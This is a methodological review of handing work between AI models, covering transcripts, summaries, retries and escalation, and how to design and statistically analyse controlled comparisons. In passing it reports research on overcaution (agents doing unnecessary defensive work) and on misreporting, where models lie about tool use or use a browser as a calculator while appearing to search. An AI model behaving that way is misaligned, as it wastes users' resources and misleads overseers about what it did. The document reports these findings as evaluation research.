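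The transcript was most useful after a failed test. At the 31 starting points that followed one, it raised Devstral's success from 19.4% to 38.7% and Qwen's from 35.5% to 48.4%. The files show what the sender changed but not which test failed or why the sender made the change. The samples are small, but the gains are consistent with test results being among the most valuable parts of a transcript.

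Two differences probably explain why the transcript helped here but hurt Opus and Sol. No receiver was far stronger than the sender, so the sender's reasoning was less likely to replace better reasoning by the receiver. The prompt also told receivers to treat the earlier agent's notes as history rather than fact and to check important claims against the files. Some receivers still trusted the sender's interpretation too much and continued with an approach that didn't work.

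None of the receivers started from the original files, so the experiment shows what a record adds once a receiver has inherited the edits, but not whether the receiver would have done better without those edits.

### What summaries lose

A long transcript eventually exceeds what a model can read, so many agents pass on a summary instead. On real tasks, it is hard to tell whether a poor summary left out something the sender had learned or the sender never learned it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building 56 small text games with hidden rules, so a reader can check any summary against the list of rules. In one game, an agent has to set two dials to match the brightness of two lamps and press two buttons in the right order within a few moves.

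Each game lasts for one "life" and awards up to five marks for progress. The layout changes from life to life while the rules stay the same, so an agent can't succeed by copying earlier moves. In the basic chain, eight agents play one life each, and each passes on a note of at most 300 characters. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks. The scores in the middle three rows come from lives five to eight.

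| What the agent has to work with | Average marks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.96 |
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 3.77 |
| A note of the same length based on all earlier lives | 4.16 |
| Its own full memory of earlier lives | 4.41 |
| A note by the game's designer | 4.96 |

Even the basic notes nearly doubled the score. This is much stronger evidence for the value of earlier attempts than the coding experiments offer, although the games' design favors this result because an agent can learn the rules only by playing and is unlikely to succeed by luck. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the weakest of the six models, almost never reached the goal when it had no note (0.6% of lives), but the designer's note raised its success rate to 95.8%. The designer's notes fit the same 300-character limit as the agents' notes, so agents could have passed on all the rules if they had known them.

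All six models scored lower in the chain than when one agent kept its full memory. After eight lives, the chain had typically reached the level that a single agent reached after about four. To find the cause, Liu ran more versions on the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost the most, 2.59 marks on average. A new agent that received the complete record of screens and actions did as well as the agent that had played all the lives (4.29 marks against 4.24), so changing agents did not lower the score. Compressing the full record into one short note lowered it by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note, instead of from the record, lowered it by another 1.82.

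Liu picked these ten games for their large losses, some of which were probably bad luck, so the last figure may be too high. On all 56 games, writing notes from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, still more than half.

This is probably because some rules become clear only after several lives. An agent sees an odd result, doesn't know that it matters, and leaves it out of the note, so the next agent can't combine it with its own observations. In 12 of the games, the later notes in GPT-6.1 Sol's basic chain stated 24% of the rules correctly, compared with 47% for notes based on the full record. Asking for evidence, revisions of the old note, or a list of open questions helped little. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score on the ten games from 1.65 to 3.83.

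The complete record did not include the earlier agents' reasoning. On its ten worst games, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.49 marks higher as a new agent with only the screens and actions than as a single agent that also remembered its own reasoning. The 95% interval (0.01 to 1.00) barely excludes zero, but the result fits the idea that observations are the part of a transcript most worth keeping. A developer who needs to shorten a transcript could therefore store the raw observations in a file and write each new summary from them.

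### Taking over a conversation

A conversation without tools leaves no edited files, so the receiving model gets only text. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which another model wrote. They tested all combinations of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA, a user asks a series of questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, each message adds instructions about form, such as required words or a maximum length, and the last reply has to follow them all.

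The baseline for each result was the receiver's score when it had written the whole conversation itself. Of the 72 switches tested on each benchmark, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF made a significant difference, compared with about four per benchmark expected by chance. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about 8 when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

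Khraishi and colleagues then asked whether they could predict these changes without testing every pair. They modeled the change when receiver B takes over from sender A as

Δ(A → B) = μ + α(A) + β(B),

where μ is the average change over all switches, α(A) is the influence of the sender, and β(B) is the susceptibility of the receiver to other models' text. A positive β means that a receiver tends to do better with another model's replies than with its own. When GPT-5-nano took over from Qwen 2.5 72B on Multi-IF, for example, the formula gives a gain of 9.5 points, and the actual gain was 12.1. For pairs left out when fitting the model, the formula explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

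If the sender and receiver terms are enough, a developer with nine models needs to estimate 18 numbers instead of testing 72 pairs. But susceptibility may partly reflect the baseline, because all of a receiver's results are measured against the score it got with its own replies. If that score were low by chance, the receiver would seem to gain from every sender, and this would appear as susceptibility in the formula. This could also help explain why susceptibility correlated only weakly between the two benchmarks (about 0.2), while influence correlated more strongly (about 0.6).

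Khraishi and colleagues note that the Multi-IF score partly reflects how well the sender followed the earlier instructions, so some of GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain may be due to Sonnet rather than to any improvement in GPT-5-nano.

Some models do poorly with their own replies, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models need to see those replies at all. Four models answered each message in 350 real conversations again, with different amounts of the history in view, and GPT-5 judged which answers were better. Three of the four models did about as well with one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies, or with only the latest exchange, as with the full text. Quality fell modestly when a placeholder, much like a null draft, replaced each earlier reply. The losses were small partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense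 without any of the history.

Despite the title, the earlier replies in this main test came from the models that the users originally talked to, so it is closer to a test of inheriting another model's conversation. In a smaller test with each model's own replies, the models often did about as well with placeholders as with the full text.

The full text can also carry errors forward. In one conversation, a user got code for the data-analysis method UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model could still see the earlier code and copied a setting that belonged to UMAP, which introduced a bug. A model that checked GPT-5.2's answers for such carryover flagged 104 of 729 (14%).

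Huang and colleagues then regenerated the 96 answers with the three most common kinds of carryover, replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared, which suggests that length alone was not the cause. However, they did not also regenerate the answers with the original history. Some of the problems would probably have disappeared then too, since the test included only answers that had already gone wrong.

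Two experiments used tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. Ganz and colleagues found that the choice of which model answers last matters most, because only that model sees the whole task. Across 535 such tasks, Opus taking over from Haiku recovered 86% of the gap between their solo scores, compared with 31% when Haiku took over from Opus. Huang and colleagues used 103 of these tasks, all math problems, and found that models solved more of them when placeholders replaced their own earlier replies. In some cases, a model had filled a gap in the problem with an invented detail and kept using it after the user supplied the real one. But removing the replies only partly restored the accuracy models have when they get the whole problem at once.

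## Retry and escalation records without a fresh-start control

Most second attempts happen in working systems or in benchmarks that allow a retry. The records show what the receiver solved after seeing the earlier attempt, but seldom what it would have solved on the same tasks without it. They can still rule out some explanations, especially when someone has run the same system more than once.

### What happened after four failed tries

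Hudes ran several versions of the workstation system described at the start. In a baseline run, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made up to ten fast tries at each of the 225 exercises. After four tries, 27 exercises were unsolved, and it solved 7 of them in six more tries. In the two-model system, 28 were unsolved after four fast tries, and two tries in reasoning mode solved 20 of them. In a repeat of the two-model run, the reasoning tries solved 14 of the 25 unsolved exercises.

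Reasoning mode clearly beat more fast tries, including earlier in the schedule. Two runs had identical settings through the first two fast tries, after which 56 exercises remained unsolved. A third fast try solved 22 of them in one run, while a first reasoning try solved 38 in the other.

None of this shows that the failed tries helped. Every try after the first came with the failing test output, and in these runs the model could also see its earlier attempts. In a separate run with other settings, Qwen used reasoning mode from the first try and solved 85.8% of the 225 exercises within two tries. Hudes doesn't report how many of the 28 open exercises it solved in that run, so we don't know how many reasoning mode would have solved without the history of failed tries.

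The nearest substitute for a fresh-start control is the comparison, mentioned earlier, between new and continued conversations. In runs with four fast tries and four reasoning tries, the reasoning tries solved 38 of 47 open exercises in new conversations (two runs) and 47 of 74 in continued ones (three runs), so keeping the old conversation doesn't seem to have helped. But the new conversations still opened with a note about the failures, and Hudes does not mention restoring the original program files.

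DeepSeek's contribution is harder to judge because it always came last and so got the hardest exercises. It solved 2 of the 8 that reached it in one run and 5 of 11 in the other. In the single-model runs, Qwen made the seventh and eighth tries, which provides a partial control.

| Model making tries seven and eight | Runs | Open after six tries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, conversation kept | 3 | 30 | 3 |
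| Qwen, new conversation since try five | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, new conversation | 2 | 19 | 7 |

DeepSeek did better than Qwen did when Qwen continued its old conversation, and about as well as Qwen did when Qwen started a new one. The new conversation may therefore have mattered as much as the new model. The counts are too small to settle this, and the same hard exercises tend to recur from run to run.

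Giving DeepSeek the original task and files for the exercises that Qwen failed six times would settle the question. An earlier run may already provide a rough version of this test. In that run, DeepSeek worked alone under different settings and solved 207 of the 225 exercises within ten tries. Its results on the exercises that later reached it in the two-model system would approximate a fresh start, and Hudes has published the data for all the runs.

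A complete restart can also solve exercises that an earlier run failed. Two identical runs of the single-model schedule left 9 and 10 exercises unsolved. The second run solved 4 of the first run's 9 failures, and the first solved 5 of the second's 10. A model may still be able to solve an exercise it has failed eight times, so a second model's success on the ninth try is weak evidence that the second model was needed.

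### What a second-try score measures

The benchmark these exercises come from normally allows two tries. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page, a model that fails the first try is shown the test errors, told that the tests are correct, and asked to fix the code. The main score is the share of exercises solved by the end of the second try, so it combines first-try ability with the effects of a second sample, the test output and the wording of the second prompt.

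A record of both tries can sometimes show that a redraw doesn't fully explain the second try's success. By the earlier formula, the average share of failed tasks that a redraw solves can't exceed the share of all tasks that the first try solved. In the first two-model run, the first try solved 85 of 225 exercises (37.8%). The second solved 84 of the remaining 140 (60%), while redraws would have solved at most about 53 on average.

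About 31 successes therefore need another explanation. The most likely is the test output, which can reveal requirements that the first prompt left unclear, though the instruction to fix the code may also have contributed. The pattern held in all 15 of Hudes's runs, so chance is an unlikely cause. First tries solved 36% to 40% of the exercises, and second tries solved 54% to 68% of the rest.

This bound can show that the feedback helped, but not that it didn't. If the second try had solved 30% of the failures, redraws alone could have accounted for all of those successes, but the feedback might still have helped, because the true redraw rate could have been 10%.

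A second run of the benchmark replaces the bound with an estimate. A researcher takes the exercises the model failed on its first try in one run and calculates the share it solved on its first try in the other. This share is the redraw rate, and anyone with saved first-try results from two runs can calculate it without running the model again.

### Rescues by a stronger agent

In *TACIT-SWITCH*, Lei and Huang (2026) built a system that decides during a run when a cheap agent should hand over to a stronger one. They tested it on 274 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Qwen3.5-9B started each task, and Qwen3.6-27B took over once a score based on warning signs, such as invalid actions and stalled progress, passed a threshold. The stronger model continued from the current game state and received up to 4,000 characters of past actions and observations.

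Compared with letting the 9B model finish, the handoffs turned 113 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. The 27B model alone solved 163 of the 274 tasks and the handoff system solved 159, so the improvement over the 9B model is not strong evidence that the two models worked well together.

The totals also give a lower bound on how many of the 9B model's failures the 27B model could solve from a fresh start. The 9B model alone solved 48 tasks and failed 226. The 27B model alone solved 163, at most 48 of which the 9B model had also solved, so it solved at least 115 of the 226 failures. The handoffs rescued 113. With one run per condition, a difference of two tasks is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the 9B model's work raised the number of rescues. The benefit of the handoffs was that they used about 12% fewer model calls, weighted by model size, than the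 27B model alone.

This kind of bound is useful only if the sender solves few tasks. In Hudes's system, Qwen solved 217 exercises before DeepSeek took over, more than the 207 DeepSeek solved alone. The same subtraction therefore gives a minimum of zero.

Lei and Huang also tested a simpler router that monitors the 9B model for four actions and then either lets it continue or switches to the 27B model. With the same threshold, this router solved 115 tasks when the 27B model restarted from the beginning and 106 when it continued from the current state. The difference could be due to chance, but again the inherited actions gave no visible benefit.

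### Solving tasks that both models had failed

Another of Lei and Huang's results looks more like proof that exploration helped. On 65 tasks that both models had failed when each worked alone from the start, the 27B model solved 12 when it took over after 16 actions by the 9B model. If neither model could solve these tasks alone, the 9B model's actions must have helped.

But "failed from the start" means that each model failed once. On 100 training tasks, Lei and Huang ran the 27B model three times with random sampling. It solved 60, 58 and 64, and the runs disagreed on 26 tasks. The redraw rate follows from these numbers:

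- The three runs had 40 + 42 + 36 = 118 failures. Pairing each with the two other runs of the same task gives 236 pairs that start with a failure.
- Each of the 26 disputed tasks supplies two pairs in which the other run succeeded, or 52 in total.
- The chance that another run succeeds where one has failed is therefore about 52/236, or 22%.

At that rate, a redraw would solve about 14 of the 65 tasks, more than the 12 solved after the handoff. The actual redraw rate on these tasks is probably lower, because the 9B model had failed them too. Still, a redraw could explain much, possibly all, of the result.

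The 27B model can also get a second draw without random sampling. At temperature 0, a rerun from the start will mostly repeat the same failure. But sixteen actions by another model change the game and the prompt, which can lead the 27B model to act differently even if those actions made no progress.

The 9B model's actions often achieved little. Working alone, it repeated an action at least three times in a row in 237 of the 274 tasks. In one task, it had to put a clean ladle on a table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. The 27B model took over after nine actions, when the only progress was that the ladle was already in hand, and finished in six more.

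To settle the question, Lei and Huang would need to run the 27B model from the start on the same 65 tasks several more times, with random sampling and only the 34 actions that remained of the usual 50. If it solved about 12 tasks per pass, the handoff would have added nothing. If it solved only two or three, the state the 9B model had reached was probably useful.

The same problem can make a handoff look harmful. In each of 75 tasks that the 9B model had failed and the 27B model had solved from the start, a teacher model marked a good moment for the handoff. The 27B model solved 56 tasks when it took over three actions before that moment, 52 when it took over at that moment, and 47 when it took over three actions later. The smallest apparent loss from inheriting the 9B model's work is therefore 19 tasks. However, the three sampling runs imply that the 27B model repeats a success only about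 86% of the time, so a fresh start would have solved about 64 of the 75. Selecting tasks on one success could therefore explain about 11 of those 19 losses.

### New models in old conversations

Developers also test new models by replaying recorded conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI cuts each ChatGPT conversation after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. It then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use, to forecast how common each will be after release.

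One test measured how much the old conversations matter by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. The source changed the measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That factor includes any change in what users asked for, so the effect of the old replies alone could be smaller or larger. The largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product. For one behavior, using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

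Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used much older conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Average errors for three GPT-5 models stayed within a factor of about three. This is weak evidence that inherited replies do no harm, because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so the new model saw at most one old reply in them. Errors were far larger for behaviors connected with tools and long tasks, but the old chats contain little of either, so the inherited replies may not be the cause.

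Replies already in the conversation can also raise a score. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call software functions during a conversation, gives the model correct earlier turns. According to the paper, the model can pick up the expected style and sequence of calls from them, which inflates its results on later turns.

The choice of conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* describes a safety test built around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. An older model would probably do better on some of these cases if it answered again, because of regression to the mean. A fair comparison therefore needs new answers from both models, since the cases were chosen because of the old model's recorded answers.

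### Real, shuffled and unrelated transcripts

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how a long transcript affects a model's manner. They stopped 57 recorded coding sessions at several points each and asked a model a question unrelated to the work, such as its favorite programming language. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual style of an AI assistant. For comparison, the model answered the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

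After one long session written by Claude, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. Many of these models came from other companies, so they were continuing a transcript that a different model had written, as the receiver does in a handoff.

Across all sessions, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 points. Shuffling the session or replacing it with an unrelated one produced nearly the same shift, so the change in manner seems to come from reading real agent work of any kind. The average size of the change is uncertain because five judge models gave results ranging from a drop of 0.17 to a rise of 0.12.

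A change in how a model writes its replies can affect its score on a test of ability. When Ding and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a single command with no introduction, its typical reply was 7 to 9 times as long after a real session as after filler. An automatic grader may reject the longer reply even if the command in it is right.

The content of the session seemed to matter more when the model had to continue the work. Three models filled in the details of the next tool call more accurately after a Claude session than after an unrelated session of the same length. This gain nearly disappeared when the Claude session concerned a different task. Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to retained facts, such as file paths and error messages. But when they counted missing or unreadable calls as failures, the gain was significant for only one of the three models.

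For a replayed conversation, an unrelated transcript is a more informative comparison than an empty prompt. If the new model behaves the same way after both transcripts, the particular history probably isn't responsible. Deleting the old replies is a less precise test because, as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, it also shortens the context and moves the remaining messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations with the model's earlier replies altered, and includes a control of matched length.

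### Tasks on either side of a threshold

If a system escalates at a fixed score, its logs can be used for one more comparison, between tasks just below and just above the threshold. These tasks should be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in success at the threshold is probably an effect of escalation. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. Suppose a system escalates at a risk score of 0.20, and solves 120 of 400 tasks just under that score and 180 of 400 just over it. Escalation then adds about 15 percentage points to the success rate near the threshold, provided that nothing else changes there.

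Lei and Huang's system would be a poor candidate for this comparison. Its score can only rise during a run, and 254 of the 274 tasks eventually crossed the threshold. Most tasks just below the threshold at one step would cross it soon afterwards, so the comparison would mainly measure the effect of handing over slightly earlier.

Below the threshold the cheap model continues, and above it a stronger model takes over with the transcript. Even a clean 15-point jump at the threshold would not show that the transcript helped, because it would combine the stronger model's ability with the transcript's effect.

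A threshold can isolate the transcript's effect if the same receiver takes over above and below it. For example, a system might pass on transcripts of up to 50,000 tokens and drop longer ones, in which case the receiver starts from the original task and files. Comparing tasks with transcripts of 49,000 and 51,000 tokens would then estimate how much the transcript helps, without a new experiment. The estimate would apply only to runs of about that length, which are likely to be among the harder ones.

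## How to design a controlled comparison

Suppose a developer has a cheap model that often fails and a stronger one that takes over with the transcript. The developer would need different comparisons to find out whether the stronger model is better, whether the cheap attempt is worth its cost, and whether the transcript contains useful findings.

### Matching the comparison to the question

A test of whether the receiver is the better model should compare its fresh starts with the sender's redraws on a whole benchmark. Using only the tasks the sender failed would bias the comparison against the sender, because those tasks are where it is weakest. Suppose two models each reliably solve 60 of 100 tasks, with 40 tasks in common. On the 40 tasks that the first model fails, the second solves 20 and the first solves none. On the tasks that the second model fails, the result is reversed. Failed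 tasks can still show which model to try next after a failure.

Testing whether the first attempt is worth making requires comparing the two-model system with the receiver working alone on the same total budget, across all tasks. The comparison must include tasks that the sender solves by itself, since they are often the main reason for having a sender.

We can test whether the transcript contains useful findings by comparing the real transcript with a null draft, using the same receiver and the same failed tasks. The resources used for the sender's attempt don't matter for this comparison.

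An experimenter should write down the main comparison before running anything, because some differences will look interesting by chance. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, promising results from an earlier stage counted only as hypotheses until a new run with fresh outputs confirmed them.

### The conditions

Except where the table says otherwise, the receiver makes the attempt, and the tasks are ones that the sender has failed.

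| Condition | What the model gets | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcript | The task, the review prompt and the sender's failed attempt | None (this is the result to explain) |
| Fresh start | The task alone | The receiver could have done as well without help |
| Sender redraw | The task alone, given to the sender | Another try by the same model would have been enough |
| Null draft | The task, the review prompt and an empty placeholder | The prompt or the format of a draft caused the gain |
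| Failure notice | The task and a statement that an earlier attempt failed | Knowing about the failure was enough |
| Transcript from another task | The task, the review prompt and a failed attempt at something else | Any realistic record of work would have had the same effect |
| Extracted facts | The task and observations from the transcript, without the attempted answer | The receiver needed to see the attempted answer |
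| Receiver's own failed attempt | The task, the review prompt and a failure by the receiver | Only the sender's attempt could have had this effect |
| Exchanged roles | The original sender gets a failed attempt by the original receiver | The effect is the same in both directions |

Few studies need all nine. Ning and colleagues used four, and Li and Li concentrated on the parts of the retry prompt.

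The extracted facts should be copies of observations, such as a failing input or the path of a faulty file, because a model that summarizes them may add new ideas. *Falsification, Not Exposure* used software to copy the facts word for word from the prompt that omitted the failed program into the prompt that included it, and then to check that the facts matched in both.

The receiver's own failed attempts exist only for tasks that it sometimes fails, so this condition should be compared with the others on those tasks alone, using new runs for each. Swapping the sender and receiver also changes the tasks, because the new sender fails different ones, so each direction needs its own baselines. The two directions can give quite different results. When Khraishi and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 finish conversations begun by GPT-5-nano, its score on questions about a passage was 4.5 points lower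 than when the earlier replies were its own. In the other direction, GPT-5-nano's score rose by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

A coding agent's failed attempt leaves behind edited files as well as a transcript. Testing all four combinations of original or edited files, with or without the transcript, separates their effects. A fresh start uses the original files and no transcript.

### Selecting tasks and freezing transcripts

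The experimenter should run the sender once on every task and save the transcript and the state of the files from each failed attempt. Every later condition should use these saved copies. If the sender wrote a new attempt for each condition, differences between the attempts could be mistaken for effects of the conditions.

A controlled comparison should measure the sender's redraw rate on new runs, because the tasks were selected for the sender's failures and its success rate in the selection run is therefore zero by definition. *Falsification, Not Exposure* selected tasks on which eight saved programs had all failed the public tests, then generated new programs for every condition, including the redraws.

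Choosing tasks that the model failed also brings in broken tasks. The 30 theorems that Li and Li's checker could not read ended up in their set of hard problems because the screening run recorded no successes on them. Running a known correct solution to each task through the tests before the experiment would catch most such cases.

A single saved failure per task may also be unusual. Li and Li took Qwen's failed proofs from an earlier screening run, and 51% of them had syntax errors, compared with 36% of Qwen's current failures on the same problems. The difference matters because most of the effect on Qwen's success came from proofs in an obsolete syntax. Averaging over two or three saved failures per task makes the result depend less on any one failure.

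### Keeping the conditions equal

Only the block of text under study should differ between prompts, but other small differences are easy to miss. In Li and Li's prompts for Qwen, the standard opening lines of a Lean file appeared only inside the failed proofs, so removing a proof also removed those lines. Replacing the proof with another theorem's proof kept them, so that comparison is better controlled.

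A controlled comparison should hold the reasoning setting and tools constant but record how much the model reasons. If seeing a transcript makes the model reason less, that is part of the transcript's effect and doesn't need correcting for.

It also helps to run all the conditions at the same time and in mixed order. Li and Li collected 640 redraws for each of 11 problems twice, about two weeks apart. They used the same prompt and random seeds both times but ran the model on a different number of graphics processors. Only 1,173 of the 7,040 proofs were identical across the two runs. The estimated chance of success within 64 tries fell from 67.1% to 62.8%, mostly because of three very hard problems. A researcher who ran one condition in each period could have mistaken that drop for a difference between the conditions.

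The prompt should not reveal who wrote the attempt unless authorship is part of the question. If it is, the comparison should present the same transcript under different labels, for instance as the receiver's own work and as another model's. Li and Li ran a similar test without including a failed proof in the prompt. Qwen solved 33 problems when told that "you" had failed and 30 when told that "someone" had, a small difference given how much its scores varied with wording.

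The feedback must not include answer keys or hidden tests, because they would cause the leakage described earlier. Scoring should include some tests whose results neither model has seen. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, the model could see up to six failed public tests, but a program counted as correct only if it also passed a hidden set. Experimenters should also search the transcripts for leaked answers, because the sender may have come across them while working.

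The last step is to check whether scoring errors affect all conditions equally. Li and Li found that 224 proofs they had counted as correct contained "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept an incomplete proof with only a warning. Of these, 217 came from prompts without a failed proof. The errors had made redraws look better than repair, and correcting them moved the comparison slightly in favor of repair.

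### Matching budgets in practice

The experimenter first gives each condition the same number of attempts, then repeats the comparison with equal tokens and equal money. In the repeats, each method works on a task until it succeeds or reaches a fixed token or spending limit.

Limiting redraws on every task to a retry loop's average number of tries favors the loop, as Li and Li point out. Suppose the loop solves half the tasks in one try and uses 19 tries on each of the others, for an average of 10. Redraws limited to 10 tries per task would have nine left over on each easy task but only about half as many tries as the loop on each hard one.

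The comparison also depends on whether the budget counts the tokens a model reads or the tokens it writes. In Li and Li's long runs with Qwen, repair matched redraws when only written tokens counted, but trailed by 40 points when each method could read 20,000 tokens. Converting both counts to money gives a single total, but that total depends on current prices and on discounts for text the provider has already processed, so a study should report the token counts as well.

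Whether to count the cost of the sender's work depends on the decision the comparison informs. In the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, a developer who has not started yet can choose between Opus alone at $0.72 per task and the handoff with the full transcript at $1.61. If Haiku is already partway through, the roughly $0.18 for its steps is already spent, so Opus alone is still cheaper, at $0.72 to restart against about $1.43 to continue.

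The two ways of counting can also give different answers. Suppose the sender costs $0.30 per task, the receiver costs $0.70 alone and $0.50 with the transcript, and the success rate is the same either way. After a failure, continuing with the transcript saves $0.20. But a failed task then costs $0.80 in total, including the sender's $0.30, which is more than the receiver alone. If the sender solves 40% of all tasks by itself, the average cost of the system is 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = $0.60, which is less than the $0.70 for the receiver alone. Without the transcript, the average would be 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70 = $0.72, so in this example using both models only saves money if the sender passes on its transcript.

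If a model summarizes the transcript, include that cost as well. Ganz and colleagues charged it to the handoff.

### Analyzing paired results

Because every condition uses the same tasks, the analysis should compare outcomes task by task. In the earlier example with 200 failed tasks, the receiver solved 76 with the null draft and 90 with the real transcript. It solved 25 tasks only with the transcript and 11 only with the null draft. *McNemar's test* uses just these 36 tasks, since the other 164 had the same outcome in both conditions. If the transcript made no difference, each of the 36 would be equally likely to go either way. With b gains and c losses, the test statistic with a continuity correction is

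(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 13² / 36 = 4.69,

which gives a p-value of about 0.03. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives nearly the same result, 0.029. Treating the two conditions as separate groups of 200 tasks would give about 0.15, because that test ignores the fact that the same tasks were easy or hard in both.

A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value alone. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual formula for the standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences by the square root of the number of tasks. Here each difference is +1, −1 or 0, and the standard error is 3.0 points. The transcript's effect is 7 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13, so the data are compatible with either a very small effect or a large one.

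A controlled comparison should report gains and losses separately. A transcript with 14 gains and no losses has the same net effect as one with 25 gains and 11 losses, but only the second gives a developer reason to look for tasks where the transcript should be withheld.

With one run per task, some of these gains and losses are luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one agent setup that led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, entirely because of a single task with a difference of 0.300. After three runs per task, the difference between the setups was not statistically significant.

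Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks, so 200 tasks with three runs each do not count as 600 tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends first averaging each task's runs. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work, does this with 200 pairs of tasks and three runs per condition.

McNemar's test does not work with these averages, because they can be fractions. A *task-level bootstrap* can provide the interval instead:

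1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, include all its runs from both conditions.
3. Calculate the difference between the conditions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With few tasks, the bootstrap can make a result look more certain than it is. In Li and Li's long runs without failed proofs in view, DeepSeek-Prover did 14.5 points worse with the correct compiler errors than with errors from other problems. The bootstrap interval, from −30.0 to −2.7, excluded zero. With only 11 problems, Li and Li could also calculate the result for all 2,048 ways of reversing the signs of the differences. This exact test gave a p-value of 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

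### Correcting for many comparisons

Nine conditions form 36 pairs. If no two conditions differed, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce about two significant results on average. *Holm's method* guards against this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies such a correction to every pair, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

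The correction can change a conclusion. If 0.03 were the smallest p-value from three planned comparisons, it would no longer count as significant, because the threshold would be 0.0167. In Li and Li's study, Qwen's successes dropped from 33 to 18 when it saw its failed proof. The p-value for that drop was 0.014, but it rose to 0.055 after correction for the six comparisons they had planned. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids the correction for that comparison.

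### How many tasks a study needs

A 50-task study with the same rates as the 200-task example would have about six gains and three losses, with an exact p-value of 0.51. With nine changed outcomes, the study would need eight gains and one loss for a p-value below 0.05. That is a net gain of 14 percentage points, twice the effect in the example.

If the true effect is 7 points and 18% of outcomes change, a 50-task study has about a 12% chance of a significant result. A 200-task study has about a 60% chance, and reaching 80% takes roughly 300 tasks. A null result from 50 tasks is poor evidence that a transcript doesn't matter.

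Repeating runs helps, but only with the part of the variation that comes from luck. If B is the variance of the transcript's true effect from task to task, W is the variance due to luck in a single run of both conditions, n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per condition, the variance of the estimated effect is

(B + W/K) / n.

The table applies this to the example, assuming that two thirds of the variation is luck.

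| Tasks | Runs per task in each condition | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | ±11.6 points |
| 50 | 4 | ±8.2 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | ±6.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | ±5.8 points |
| 200 | 4 | ±4.1 points |

With 200 runs per condition, running 200 tasks once each gives a better estimate than running 50 tasks four times each. Repeated runs are most useful when there are no more failed tasks to add, or when the goal is to learn which tasks the transcript helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons that accounts for several answers per question.

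*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested feedback for code editing on 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The smallest difference in correctness it could reliably detect was still between 3 and 21 points, depending on the model.

Run counts published for whole benchmarks can mislead here. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates that detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference about 36. These estimates account for variation between runs of a fixed benchmark, but not for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

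Pilot studies also tend to make planning too optimistic, because researchers follow up the effects that looked large. Before its main run, *Falsification, Not Exposure* had an estimated 72% chance of confirming one of its two main effects and an 83% chance of confirming the other, if they were as large as in the earlier stage. If they were half as large, the chances fell to between 16% and 38%. Planning for a smaller effect than the pilot found is safer.

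### Problems that remain

No null draft is neutral. The multiple-choice placeholders that Ning and colleagues used, for example, include a disclaimer that gives the receiver a reason to ignore them, which a real draft doesn't. A placeholder without a disclaimer might confuse the receiver or look like a mistake. Even meaningless text can affect the result. Li and Li tried adding five strings of random words to the instruction for Qwen, and one raised the success rate of single attempts by 3.0 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. Using at least two null drafts shows how much the result depends on the choice of draft. If the content effect is positive with one and negative with the other, the experiment has not established that the transcript helps.

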